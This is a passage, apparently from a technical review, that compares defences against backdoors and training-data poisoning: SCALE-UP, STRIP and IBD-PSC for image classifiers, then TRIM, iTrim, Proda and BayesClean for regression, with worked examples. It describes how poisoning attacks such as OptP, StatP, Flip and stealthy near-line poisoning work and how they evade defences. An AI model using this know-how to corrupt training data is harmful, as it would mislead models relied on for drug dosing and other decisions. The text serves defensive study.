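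SCALE-UP improves on STRIP most against the attacks where blending does the most harm. Against BATT, SCALE-UP scored 0.959 and STRIP 0.449, and against ISSBA they scored 0.942 and 0.364. But against the input-aware attack on the ImageNet subset, SCALE-UP scored only 0.322 and STRIP 0.528, so replacing one disturbance with another can also make detection worse.

IBD-PSC did well against every attack in the table, but Hou and colleagues designed it, and their own results show signs of weakness. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough scaling makes the model assign every input to the target class. Triggered inputs are already assigned to that class, so their prediction stays the same, while predictions for clean inputs from other classes change. By the same reasoning, clean images that belong to the target class should also keep their prediction and be wrongly flagged. This seldom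 happened with most attacks, because the altered models also became less confident about those images. Against WaNet, however, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69% of clean target-class images, compared with 8% of those from other classes. In the face-recognition example, the system would often turn away the person whose access the attacker wants.

Hou and colleagues also tested attackers who know how IBD-PSC works and train the model to classify clean images correctly even after scaling, which would make clean images look as stable as triggered ones. The detector's AUROC stayed at or above 0.979 for BadNets and BATT but fell to 0.819 for WaNet. The defence held up as well as it did largely because it chooses which layers to scale by testing the finished model, so the attacker can't easily predict which ones to prepare for. The drop for WaNet came when the attacker gave evasion a weight of only 1%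 during training, the lowest of the four settings tested, so an even lower weight might have reduced the AUROC further.

IBD-PSC's results against cover-example attacks are encouraging but incomplete. Against Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack, it wrongly flagged 3% of clean images from ordinary classes and 4.3% from the target class, while SCALE-UP flagged 26% and 94%. When Hou and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 2% to 10%, IBD-PSC's AUROC stayed above 0.98 against three attacks. But they kept the attack success rate above 80% in all of these tests, so the results don't cover the deliberately weak backdoors that defeated STRIP in 2026.

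IBD-PSC also requires more access than STRIP. The defender must be able to change the model's parameters, and the model must have batch-normalisation layers to scale. A company that uses someone else's classifier over the internet can run STRIP if the service returns probabilities, or SCALE-UP if it returns only a class, but not IBD-PSC.

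## How does TRIM fit a regression to partly poisoned data?

Unlike RONI and STRIP, TRIM changes the training procedure. In linear regression, every training point affects the fitted line, so one poisoned point can change every prediction.

### Why a few points can tilt a line

Ordinary regression uses least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, the differences between the model's predictions and the recorded values. Squaring gives large residuals extra weight. A residual of 4 adds as much to the sum as sixteen residuals of 1, so least squares allows many small errors to reduce one large one.

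Take four clean points, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and fit a line through the origin, y = wx. The least-squares slope is

$$w=\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}$$

which gives 30/30 = 1. If an attacker adds the point (4,0), the slope falls to 30/46, or 0.65, and every prediction drops by about a third.

A poisoned point's effect depends on its position as well as its error. A point at (1,−3) is also 4 below the true line, but it would lower the slope only to 0.87, because points further from the origin have more leverage on a line through the origin. Statisticians call a point with unusual input values a leverage point. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) explain in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* that such points attract the least-squares fit, so harmful ones often don't stand out afterwards.

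Adding a second poisoned point at (4,0) lowers the slope to 0.48, which leaves residuals of about 1.94 at each poisoned point and 2.06 at the clean point (4,4). Statisticians call this masking, because the poisoned points pull the line towards themselves and no longer stand out as outliers. A defender who fitted the line once and removed the point with the largest residual would remove a clean one, and the slope would fall further, to 0.30.

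### The problem and the algorithm

Jagielski and colleagues therefore choose the line and the points together. If the training set has N points and the defender believes that n of them are clean, TRIM tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\; L(D^{I},\theta)\quad\text{where } I\subset\{1,\dots,N\},\; |I|=n$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, I is the list of points to keep, and D^I is the data on that list. The loss L is the mean squared error (MSE) on the kept points, plus a penalty in some versions of regression. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, and LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero. Both penalties discourage very large weights.

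TRIM may keep some poisoned points, but only those that lie close to the line through the other kept points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that such points do little harm.

Trying every possible list is out of the question. There are about 10²⁷⁰ ways to choose 1,000 points from 1,250. But each half of the problem is easy by itself. With the right line, a defender could simply keep the n points closest to it, and with the right points, ordinary regression would find the line. TRIM alternates between the two:

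1. Pick n of the N points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use this model to calculate the squared residuals of all N points.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest squared residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing, then return the last model.

A point that TRIM leaves out in one round can come back in the next, because step 2 covers the whole training set every time.

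### A good start and a bad one

In the example with one poisoned point, N is 5 and n is 4. Suppose TRIM happens to start from (1,1), (2,2), (4,4) and the poison. The slope is 21/37, or 0.57. If it starts from (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and the poison, the slope is 14/30, or 0.47. The squared residuals after these first fits are:

| Point | First start (slope 0.57) | Second start (slope 0.47) |
|---|---|---|
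| (1,1) | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| (2,2) | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| (3,3) | 1.68 | 2.56 |
| (4,4) | 2.99 | 4.55 |
| (4,0), poisoned | 5.15 | 3.48 |

From the first starting subset, the poisoned point has the largest squared residual, so TRIM drops it, brings back (3,3) and finds a slope of exactly 1. From the second, (4,4) has the largest squared residual, so TRIM keeps the same four points as before. The loss doesn't change, and the algorithm stops with the poisoned point still in the subset and (4,4), a clean point, excluded.

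The outcome depends on whether the first slope is above or below 0.5, where the line passes halfway between (4,4) and (4,0). Of the five possible starting sets, only the one that leaves out (4,4) gives a slope below 0.5, so a single random start succeeds four times out of five. When it fails, TRIM does worse than no defence. Its slope of 0.47 gives an MSE of 2.13 on the four clean points, compared with 0.91 for ordinary least squares fitted to all five points.

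The defender can identify the better result by its lower loss, without knowing which point is poisoned. The good run ends with a loss of 0 and the bad one with 1.87. If the defender runs TRIM from ten random starts and keeps the result with the lowest loss, the defence fails only if all ten starts are bad, which has a probability of about one in ten million here.

### The debt to least trimmed squares

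Statisticians have used this approach since 1984, when Peter Rousseeuw introduced least trimmed squares. That method minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals and ignores the others. Without a penalty, TRIM's problem is the same, with n in place of h. The alternating step also predates TRIM, and statisticians call it a concentration step.

The version with a LASSO penalty also predates TRIM. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, minimised

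$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} r_{(i)}^2+h\lambda\sum_{j}|\beta_j|$$

where r²₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest squared residual, the β_j are the model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing this by h gives TRIM's LASSO loss. They wanted to protect an analysis of cancer cells from outliers, with 59 observations and 22,283 possible predictors, and had no attacker in mind.

Alfons and colleagues' algorithm differs from TRIM mainly in how it starts. It uses 500 starts, each based on a fit to just three random points. It runs two concentration steps from each start, then continues with the ten best until the results stop changing. A small starting set is more likely to be free of outliers. If 20% of the data is poisoned, three random points are all clean about 51% of the time, so roughly 250 of the 500 starts would be clean. TRIM as published has only one start, and a random 1,000 of 1,250 points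 would contain about 200 poisoned ones. Its first line is therefore likely to be about as distorted as an undefended fit, and TRIM succeeds only if the poisoned points still have large residuals from that line. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, also runs least trimmed squares from many random subsets and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

Alfons and colleagues also added a last step that TRIM lacks. After trimming, they estimate how much the residuals of ordinary points vary, restore any discarded points whose residuals fall within the normal range, and refit the model. This recovers good data when the trimming removes too much.

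Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that trimmed losses come from robust statistics. They describe their contribution as applying these losses to regression with penalties when an attacker is present, and testing the result. Three of them had already worked on an earlier method closer to TRIM, published in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017). That method compresses the features into fewer dimensions and then fits a trimmed regression, which requires that a few underlying dimensions describe the features well. TRIM works on the original features, so it doesn't need that assumption.

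The same alternation can be applied beyond linear regression. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) repeatedly select the examples with the lowest current loss and retrain on those. They chose this approach because they had observed that, in various settings, training accuracy develops differently on clean and bad examples.

### What the theorems promise

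The first theorem about TRIM is that it always stops. Refitting the model to the same points cannot increase the loss, and neither can replacing the kept points with ones that have smaller residuals. There are only finitely many lists of n points, so the loss cannot keep falling forever. The number of possible lists is too large for this to give a useful limit on the running time, but TRIM needed at most a few dozen rounds in the experiments.

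TRIM can stop at a wrong answer, as it does almost immediately from the bad start in the example. Alfons and colleagues proved that their algorithm also stops, and described the result as a local minimum. Neither half of the alternation can improve it, but a better solution may exist elsewhere, which is why they used so many starts.

The second theorem limits the damage. Let α be the ratio of poisoned to clean points, θ* the model trained on the clean data D_tr alone, and θ̂ the best possible solution to TRIM's problem. If α < 1, there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean points for which

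$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,L(D_{tr},\theta^\star)$$

The proof relies on the n clean points being one of the sets that TRIM could choose, which means the best solution's loss is no higher than the clean model's. At most αn of the kept points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The squared errors of these clean points add up to no more than the total for all n kept points, so their average is at most 1/(1 − α) times the average over all n.

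The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the poison, which is unusual. Earlier guarantees for regression under attack often required, for example, that the features follow a particular kind of distribution. But the guarantee weakens as the share of poison grows:

| Poisoning rate | α | Limit on error, relative to the clean model's loss | Share of clean points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
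| 4% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 12% | 0.14 | 1.16 | 86% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.00 | 33% |

Jagielski and colleagues give the factor as at most 1.25 when α is no more than 0.2. This is correct, but their experiments used poisoning rates up to 20%, where α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The bound also applies only to the best possible solution, which TRIM may not find. In the worked example the clean model has no error, so the best solution must have no error on at least three clean points. A slope of 1 meets this condition, but the slope of 0.47 that TRIM returns from the bad start misses all four clean points, so the bound fails for that model. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that least trimmed squares is equivalent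 to a problem known to be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

Even the best solution may be badly wrong for the clean points outside D′. Suppose a hospital has 100 genuine patient records, and 25 of the patients carry a gene variant that means they need about 20 mg of a drug a week. The attacker adds 25 invented carriers, all on exactly 60 mg. TRIM has to keep 100 of the 125 records. The genuine carriers' doses vary a little and the invented ones are identical, so the lowest loss comes from keeping the 75 non-carriers and the 25 invented carriers. The model then predicts 60 mg for every real carrier. This doesn't violate the theorem, because its guarantee covers 75 clean points and the model fits the 75 non-carriers well.

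Jagielski and colleagues argue that if α is small, the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data, because the clean data all comes from the same source. That would be reasonable if D′ were a random sample, but it contains the clean points that survived trimming, and an attacker can influence which ones survive.

Alfons and colleagues proved a different kind of guarantee for the LASSO version, based on the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to push the model's weights arbitrarily far. For ordinary LASSO, one point is enough. For the trimmed version, if the defender keeps 1,000 of 1,250 points, the attacker must replace 251, one more than the number left out. This guarantee, too, applies to the best solution. It also doesn't ensure accurate predictions, since weights can stay finite and still predict poorly.

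### The attacks used to test it

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three public data sets:

- Medical records of 5,700 patients, used to predict the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.
- Loans from the Lending Club platform, used to predict the interest rate.
- Sale records of 1,460 houses, used to predict the price.

The experiments used 1,400 records from each data set, with every value scaled to between 0 and 1, split equally into training, validation and test sets. Each training set had about 467 clean points, plus poison added at rates from 4% to 20%. Each result is an average over five runs.

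The stronger of their two attacks, OptP, solves the attacker's optimisation problem approximately. It copies real records, moves the copies' recorded values towards the opposite end of the range, and then adjusts the copies step by step in whatever direction most increases the model's error. An older attack on classifiers, which they adapted as a baseline, adjusts only the features. In most of the tests OptP also adjusts the recorded value, which is possible because in regression that value is a number instead of a fixed class. They used whichever variant of OptP did the most damage to each model and data set.

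At a 20% poisoning rate, the baseline attack on a LASSO model of house prices produced an MSE of 0.054, and the best variant produced 0.369, nearly seven times as much. With prices scaled from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, more than half the range between the cheapest and the most expensive house. The MSE was already 0.369 at a 12% poisoning rate, so raising the rate to 20% made no difference.

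StatP, the statistical attack, needs much less information than OptP. It generates points with the same average and spread as the training data, pushes their features to the ends of the range, and gives each point whichever extreme target value harms the model more. The attacker must estimate the data's averages and correlations and be able to query the model, but doesn't need the training set or the type of regression. On house prices, StatP took about a tenth of a second, while OptP took 337 seconds against ridge regression and 408 against LASSO. StatP usually did less damage, though it beat OptP by 11% against LASSO on the loan data.

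The warfarin data show what such errors could mean in practice. Jagielski and colleagues compared the doses predicted before and after OptP poisoned 20% of the training set:

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

For a patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% would raise the weekly dose to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients still had their dose changed by at least 75%. The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table gives quantiles, so each figure is the minimum change for a given share of patients. All the figures are for models without a defence.

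### How TRIM compared with other defences

Jagielski and colleagues report that, for ridge regression and LASSO on all three data sets, TRIM's MSE on the test data was at most 1% above that of a model trained only on clean data. This is far better than the theorem's factor of 1.33.

For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's MSE was 6.4% lower than the clean model's. TRIM keeps as many points as there were clean ones, so if it had removed all the poison, it would have trained on the same data as the clean model. The lower error suggests that it discarded some clean records and kept an equal number of poisoned ones that did no harm.

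They compared TRIM with RONI and two standard methods from statistics. Huber regression squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the pull of outliers. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample, counts how many of the other points lie far from it, and tries another sample if there are too many. The table shows the results for ridge regression on house prices under the OptP attack, with the clean model's MSE set to 1, along with the average running times on that data set:

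| Defence | MSE relative to the clean model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – |
| Huber | 198 | 7.86 seconds |
| RONI | 71 | 15.69 seconds |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 0.33 seconds |
| TRIM | About 1 | 0.02 seconds |

Error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence, and more than three times as high with Huber regression. Hubert and colleagues had explained in 2008 that estimators of Huber's type can break down under even a tiny share of bad leverage points, because they limit the effect of a large residual but not of an extreme input.

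Jagielski and colleagues attribute RONI's failure to the small effect of each poisoned point. The validation data may also have contributed. In this test, RONI used a validation set of 50 points that could contain poison, although RONI's designers had assumed a trusted sample. At a poisoning rate of 20%, about ten would be poisoned. If a model is off by 0.05 on clean points and 0.6 on poisoned ones, the poison accounts for 97% of the total squared error. RONI would then favour training points that help the model predict the poison. The problem is worse in regression than in a spam filter because squaring the errors gives the points with the largest errors most of the influence.

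TRIM is faster than RONI because it trains fewer models. It fits one model per round, while RONI has to test every point separately. On house prices, RONI took nearly 800 times as long as TRIM. On the medical data, TRIM again took 0.02 seconds and RONI took 14.80.

Jagielski and colleagues report even larger improvements in their headline comparisons, which come from individual tests with especially wide gaps. TRIM improved on Huber's MSE by a factor of 1,295, on RANSAC's by 75 and on RONI's by 71. On house prices with ridge regression, however, the gap between TRIM and RANSAC was less than fivefold. The researchers also tried a 2013 method by Chen, Caramanis and Mannor. In one case it increased the undefended model's error by a factor of 63,087, but the data did not meet the method's assumptions.

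The experiments compare TRIM with Huber regression and RANSAC, but not with least trimmed squares. The algorithm Alfons and colleagues had published five years earlier is closer to TRIM than either of the methods tested. The results therefore support trimming as a defence against these attacks, but they don't show that TRIM is better than earlier trimming methods.

The attacks were also easier for TRIM to counter because neither OptP nor StatP takes the trimming into account. Both choose points to do the most harm to a model trained on all the data. These points often have values at the top or bottom of the range, far from a line fitted to the clean data, so they tend to have large residuals. An attacker who knew about TRIM would choose points that do less harm individually but stay closer to the line.

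Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM another advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned points. RANSAC used this number too, to decide when a model had few enough outliers. A real defender has to estimate it, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* found that TRIM's success depends heavily on an accurate estimate.

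## When does TRIM keep the poison or discard good data?

TRIM keeps some poison if the defender sets it to discard too few points, and it discards some good data if the defender sets it to discard too many. Even with the right number, it makes both errors when the poisoned points have smaller residuals than some of the clean ones.

### Guessing the poisoned share

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger measured the harm from a wrong guess in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. They used a new attack called Flip. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but has some data similar to the training set and knows the range of plausible target values. Flip takes records whose target values are near one end of that range and moves those values to the other end, leaving the features unchanged. For example, a patient who needs very little warfarin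 then appears in the data with the highest plausible dose.

Poison amounting to 4% of the data roughly doubled the MSE of most of the seven kinds of regression tested, averaged over 26 data sets. Much less poison can matter in practice. The warfarin records came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. With 2% poison, slightly more than one average contributor's share, the median of the seven models' average dose errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and about a fifth fewer patients got a prediction within 20% of the right dose.

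Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, whereas in the 2018 tests it had done far worse than no defence. The results probably differ because Flip keeps the features of real records, so it doesn't create the extreme leverage points that defeat Huber regression.

Müller and colleagues then poisoned the warfarin, loan and house-price data at 4% and ran TRIM with estimates of the poisoning rate from 0% to 10%, in steps of two percentage points. The error on separate test data was lowest at the correct estimate and rose on both sides of it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 clean points and 40 poisoned ones, so α is 0.04. A defender who guesses 0.02 keeps 1,020 points, at least 20 of them poisoned. A defender who guesses 0.10 keeps 945, so even if TRIM removes all the poison, it also discards 55 clean points.

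Developers usually choose a setting like this by trying several values and comparing the errors on a validation set. Here, a validation set drawn from the same data would contain poison too.

### Searching for the share

The proposed solution, iTrim, looks at the training loss instead. It works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum plausible share of poison and several evenly spaced candidates from zero up to that maximum.
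2. Run TRIM with each candidate and record the loss on the points it keeps.
3. Find the first candidate whose loss differs from the previous candidate's by less than a threshold, which Müller and colleagues set at 0.001.
4. Run TRIM with that candidate.

The loss falls steeply as long as each step removes more poison with very large residuals. After that, TRIM removes ordinary points and the loss hardly changes. Suppose the true share of poison is 4% and the losses at assumed shares of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% are 0.030, 0.015, 0.0010, 0.0008 and 0.0007. The curve bends at 4%, but the first change smaller than 0.001 comes between 4% and 6%, so the rule as printed chooses 6%. Because the rule picks the higher of the two shares it compares, it can never choose zero, and it would discard about 2% of the points in a clean data set. Closer spacing would reduce the overshoot, but it would also make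 every change smaller, so the search might stop while poison remained.

In the test on all 26 data sets, Müller and colleagues poisoned up to 10% of the data with Flip. They gave TRIM a fixed estimate of 14% poison and iTrim a maximum of 14%. iTrim had lower test errors throughout, especially when there was little poison. Part of that gap arose because TRIM's estimate was always too high. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim brought the median dose error back to 8.51, almost the same as with no attack. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

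iTrim's search works because Flip produces very large residuals. If the poison lies close to the clean data, removing it doesn't sharply reduce the loss, so the loss curve has no bend for iTrim to detect.

### A start that was already clean

In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues got worse results from TRIM than its designers had, and found a likely reason in the designers' code. The code put the poisoned rows after the n clean ones and made TRIM's first fit on the first n rows, so TRIM started from exactly the clean data instead of the random selection that the published algorithm calls for. This casts doubt on the 2018 finding that TRIM came within 1% of a clean model.

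Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows and tested TRIM again with ridge regression, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. They ran two versions of the attack that Jagielski and colleagues had used. One starts by pushing the recorded values to the ends of the range, and the other by mirroring them, so that 0.3 becomes 0.7. The table shows the change in average MSE compared with no defence, so a positive number means the defence increased the error. N-LID is Weerasinghe and colleagues' own method.

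| Data set | TRIM, extreme values | TRIM, mirrored values | N-LID, extreme values | N-LID, mirrored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | −38.1% | −70.4% | −66.8% | −67.7% |
| Loans | −1.6% | −0.7% | −12.2% | −8.6% |
| Radio network | +31.8% | +6.8% | +0.3% | −3.5% |
| Power grid | −6.7% | −1.0% | −2.8% | −0.1% |
| Computer hardware | −86.2% | −62.0% | −76.1% | −76.6% |

In the 2018 test on house prices, TRIM cut the error of ridge regression by about 98%. On the radio data, the defender would have done better without TRIM. That data came from a simulation in which the model estimates how likely a transmitter is to belong to a hostile agent. The two experiments differ in more than the order of the rows, so TRIM's starting point may not explain the whole difference in results.

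N-LID compares how the data spreads out around each point with how it spreads out around that point's neighbours, and gives less weight to points where the two don't match. It doesn't use residuals or need to know how much poison there is. It avoided the large failure on the radio data, but TRIM did better on the power grid.

Small random starts are another way to avoid depending on one lucky fit. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, use them in a defence called Proda. It draws many small groups of points, fits a line to each, finds the n points closest to each line and refits the model to those. It keeps the result with the lowest error. This is close to the approach that Alfons and colleagues had published in 2013, but with a formula for the number of groups. If the poisoning rate is r and each group has g points, a group is entirely clean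 with a probability of (1 − r)^g. To reduce the chance of having no clean group to one in 100,000, the defender needs

$$b=\frac{\ln(0.00001)}{\ln\left(1-(1-r)^g\right)}$$

groups. At a poisoning rate of 20%, 38 groups of six points are enough. Groups of 50 points give a more reliable line, but the defender needs about 807,000 of them.

Wen and colleagues recommend Proda partly because its running time has a limit, while TRIM could in theory try an astronomical number of subsets. But they estimate that TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda takes 807 seconds with groups of 50 points and 7,513 seconds with groups of 60. (They assumed a speed of 1,000 iterations per microsecond, but the figures fit 1,000 per second.) They also require each group to have more points than the data has features, and they tested Proda on only three to eight features per data set. The full house-price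 data has 274 features, so Proda would need about 5 × 10²⁷ groups. Penalised regression can work with fewer points, as it did in Alfons and colleagues' three-point starts.

When the share of poison is unknown, Wen and colleagues advise the defender to assume 20%, and say the only drawback is extra computing time. Müller and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this advice because the two papers measured different things. Wen and colleagues appear to report errors on the points that the defence kept. On the warfarin data, for example, the error was 0.003 after Proda and 0.036 for the clean model. Discarding more of the badly predicted points will nearly always lower this error, even if the model gets no better at predicting new cases. Even on this measure, the error stayed above the clean model's when the defender underestimated the share of poison. When the true share was 20% and the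 defender assumed 10%, the error on house prices was 0.075, compared with 0.03 for the clean model and 0.10 with no defence.

The same paper introduces an attack called Nopt, which chooses points to maximise the error on the clean and poisoned training data together. Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack in every test, though some of the difference may be error on the attacker's own points. TRIM still defended well against Nopt.

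### Poison that looks ordinary

Many poisoned points can shift a model a long way even if each is only slightly wrong, and TRIM can make the shift worse. Jagielski and colleagues claim that poison close to the clean data does little harm, which is reasonable only when there are few such points.

In a simple example, a regression with no input features predicts the same delivery time for every parcel. Eight genuine parcels took 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days to arrive, so the right prediction is the average, 4.5 days. An attacker adds four parcels recorded as taking 7 days, which is within the genuine range. Training on all 12 gives a prediction of 5.33 days. If TRIM starts from there and keeps eight parcels, it drops the ones that took 1, 2, 3 and 8 days, and the prediction rises to 6.25. In the next round it brings back the 8-day parcel and drops the 4-day one. The prediction rises to 6.75,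 and TRIM stops.

TRIM has kept all four poisoned points and discarded four clean ones. The MSE on the genuine parcels is 5.25 for the clean model, 5.94 with no defence and 10.3 with TRIM. More random starts don't help here, unlike in the earlier example of a bad start, because TRIM has already found the eight points with the lowest possible loss.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack that searches for poison of this kind. They argue that an attacker has good reason to prefer many mild points to a few extreme ones, because a defender who notices the attack may throw away the whole training set. Factories also tend to buy sensors from a few suppliers, so someone who can break into one sensor can often break into many with little extra effort.

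The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\;\delta\,L(D_{val},\theta^\star)-(1-\delta)\,R(D_p)$$

where L is the poisoned model's error on validation data, R is the risk of detection, and δ is the weight the attacker gives to damage. (The paper writes α for this weight, which has nothing to do with the ratio of poisoned to clean points.) When δ is 1 the attacker ignores detection, and when it is 0.1 stealth matters most. The paper also rescales the two terms, because otherwise one could swamp the other.

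Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define R using two lines parallel to the line fitted to the clean data, one standard deviation of the residuals above and below it. R is the average squared distance of the poison from the upper line, multiplied by its average squared distance from the lower line. For a single point, the risk is zero on either of these lines. If a point on the fitted line has a risk of 1, a point two standard deviations away has a risk of 9, and a point three away has a risk of 64. The attack therefore tends to place points about one standard deviation from the fitted line. If the clean residuals are normally distributed, almost a third of the clean points are further from the line than this.

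The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and designs the poison against an undefended model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this attack on linear regression with four data sets: loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 points, and the poisoning rate from 0% to 45%. They compared TRIM with Huber regression and with SEVER, which looks for points that have an unusually large influence on the model's parameters.

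Stealthier attacks, which had a lower δ, caused less error in the undefended model. But when δ was 0.1, most of the defences produced larger test errors than no defence. Even against the attack that ignored detection, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. TRIM and SEVER generally did well when there was little poison and worse when there was a lot. With enough poison, the fitted line moves so far that clean points can have larger residuals than poisoned ones, and TRIM then removes the clean points.

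The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRIM. In the tests on real data, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set every defence that needs a preset rejection rate to reject 40% of the points, whatever the true poisoning rate. If 100 of 1,000 points are poisoned, TRIM then discards at least 300 clean ones. A mild attack does little damage to an undefended model, so losing that many clean points could easily outweigh the benefit of removing the poison. The results therefore don't separate the harm caused by the attack's stealth from the harm caused by the setting. But a simulated example suggests that the setting isn't the whole explanation, because TRIM was given the correct number of poisoned points and still began to miss some once they made up about 24% of the data.

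### Rejecting points by uncertainty

The same paper proposes a replacement for TRIM called BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. The variance for an input x is

$$\sigma^2(x)=s^2+x^\top\Sigma x$$

where s² is the estimated noise in the recorded values and Σ describes how uncertain the model is about its weights. BayesClean accepts points within half a standard deviation of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects those further away. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged points as well.

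BayesClean doesn't require the defender to specify how many points to remove or to have trusted data. Poison that doesn't fit the clean data raises the estimate of the noise, which widens the band of accepted points. In the simulated example, BayesClean still filtered out the poison at a poisoning rate of 30%. On the real data, it was about as good as the other defences against small, aggressive attacks, and better than most of them once the poisoning rate passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, an older method that uses a small set of trusted points, also did well except on the Boston house prices.

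BayesClean may discard a lot of clean data. If the clean residuals follow a bell curve and the model estimates their spread correctly, about 62% of clean points lie more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. The printed formula also doesn't match the description. It compares the size of the recorded value with the size of the prediction plus a margin, so with a prediction of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, it would accept a recorded value of 0.

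The attack in these tests wasn't designed to evade BayesClean. It's meant to place points about one standard deviation from the clean line, where BayesClean would reject them unless the poison had widened the band. An adaptive attacker could move the points closer to the line and use more of them, or try to widen the band first. The paper doesn't test BayesClean against either approach.

### Who loses when TRIM removes honest data

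TRIM can't distinguish a false record from a true record of an unusual case, because both have large residuals. Regression tends to fit common cases best, so the true records that TRIM removes first are often those of unusual cases.

Suppose 90 of 100 patients need 35 mg of a drug a week, and the other ten carry a gene variant and need 15 mg. The data includes the variant as a feature, so ordinary least squares would predict both doses correctly. Ridge regression shrinks the weight on the variant, and with a penalty strength of 0.06 it predicts about 34 mg for most patients and 22 mg for the carriers. Nobody has poisoned the data, but a cautious defender sets TRIM to leave out ten points. If TRIM starts from this fit, it removes the ten carriers. The new model has no examples of carriers and predicts 35 mg for everybody.

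The carriers' predicted doses are now 20 mg too high instead of 7 mg. Predictions for the other 90 patients are slightly better, and the loss on the kept data is zero, so the training results look excellent. The extra step in Alfons and colleagues' method, which restores discarded points with normal residuals, wouldn't bring the carriers back, because their doses are far from the new model's predictions.

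Average errors can hide this kind of damage. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that, with no poison in the training data, all the defences they tested did about as well as an undefended model. They suggest that their data sets contain so much redundant information that losing some points hardly matters. That may hold for the average patient but not for a group with only ten records. A defender can check by comparing errors for each group before and after trimming, if a trusted test set includes enough people from each. An attacker can also exploit this weakness in a subpopulation attack, which uses poisoned data to corrupt the model's predictions for just one group.

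### Classifiers and neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi's version of trimming also works with neural networks, but TRIM's guarantee of stopping doesn't apply to them, because a new training run can end with a higher loss than the last one.

A more serious difficulty is that flexible models can fit both the poison and the clean data. Müller and colleagues noticed this when they used StatP, the statistical attack from 2018, on nonlinear models. Poison amounting to 10% of the data raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. StatP puts its points in the far corners of the feature space, where there is hardly any real data, so the network can fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere. The poison did little damage, but it would also have had small residuals. Flip is more effective because it pairs realistic features with a false value, which contradicts the real records nearby.

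Trimming did work for a neural network against Flip. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, the network's average dose error rose from 10.05 to 12.33, and iTrim brought it down to 9.86. For support vector regression, another nonlinear model, iTrim reduced the error from 12.52 to 11.19, which was still above the 10.85 on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' stealthy attack, which they tested on small networks with two hidden layers using the loan and heart-disease data, was harder to counter. The undefended networks had larger errors than linear regression, and on the loan data TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER generally helped less than they had with linear models. BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but the defences often made the networks worse.

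In a classifier, a poisoned example with a wrong label tends to have a high loss until the network memorises it, so trimming is more likely to catch it before then. A clean-label poisoned example may never have a high loss, because its label is the one the model would predict.

Backdoors can reverse the ranking. The digit classifier in the 2019 STRIP tests had learned its trigger almost perfectly, so it would have a very low loss on the attacker's training examples, all labelled 7. A defender who trimmed this training set by loss at the end of training would probably keep the triggered digits and discard badly written genuine ones.

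## What do tests of several defences side by side show?

Poison can skew any filter fitted to the poisoned data, because the attacker's examples help set the standard for what looks normal. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to exploit this weakness and tested them against five filters.

### Five filters under the same attacks

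With each filter, the defender scores every training example for how unusual it looks, discards the most unusual 5% of each class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The filters differ in what they measure:

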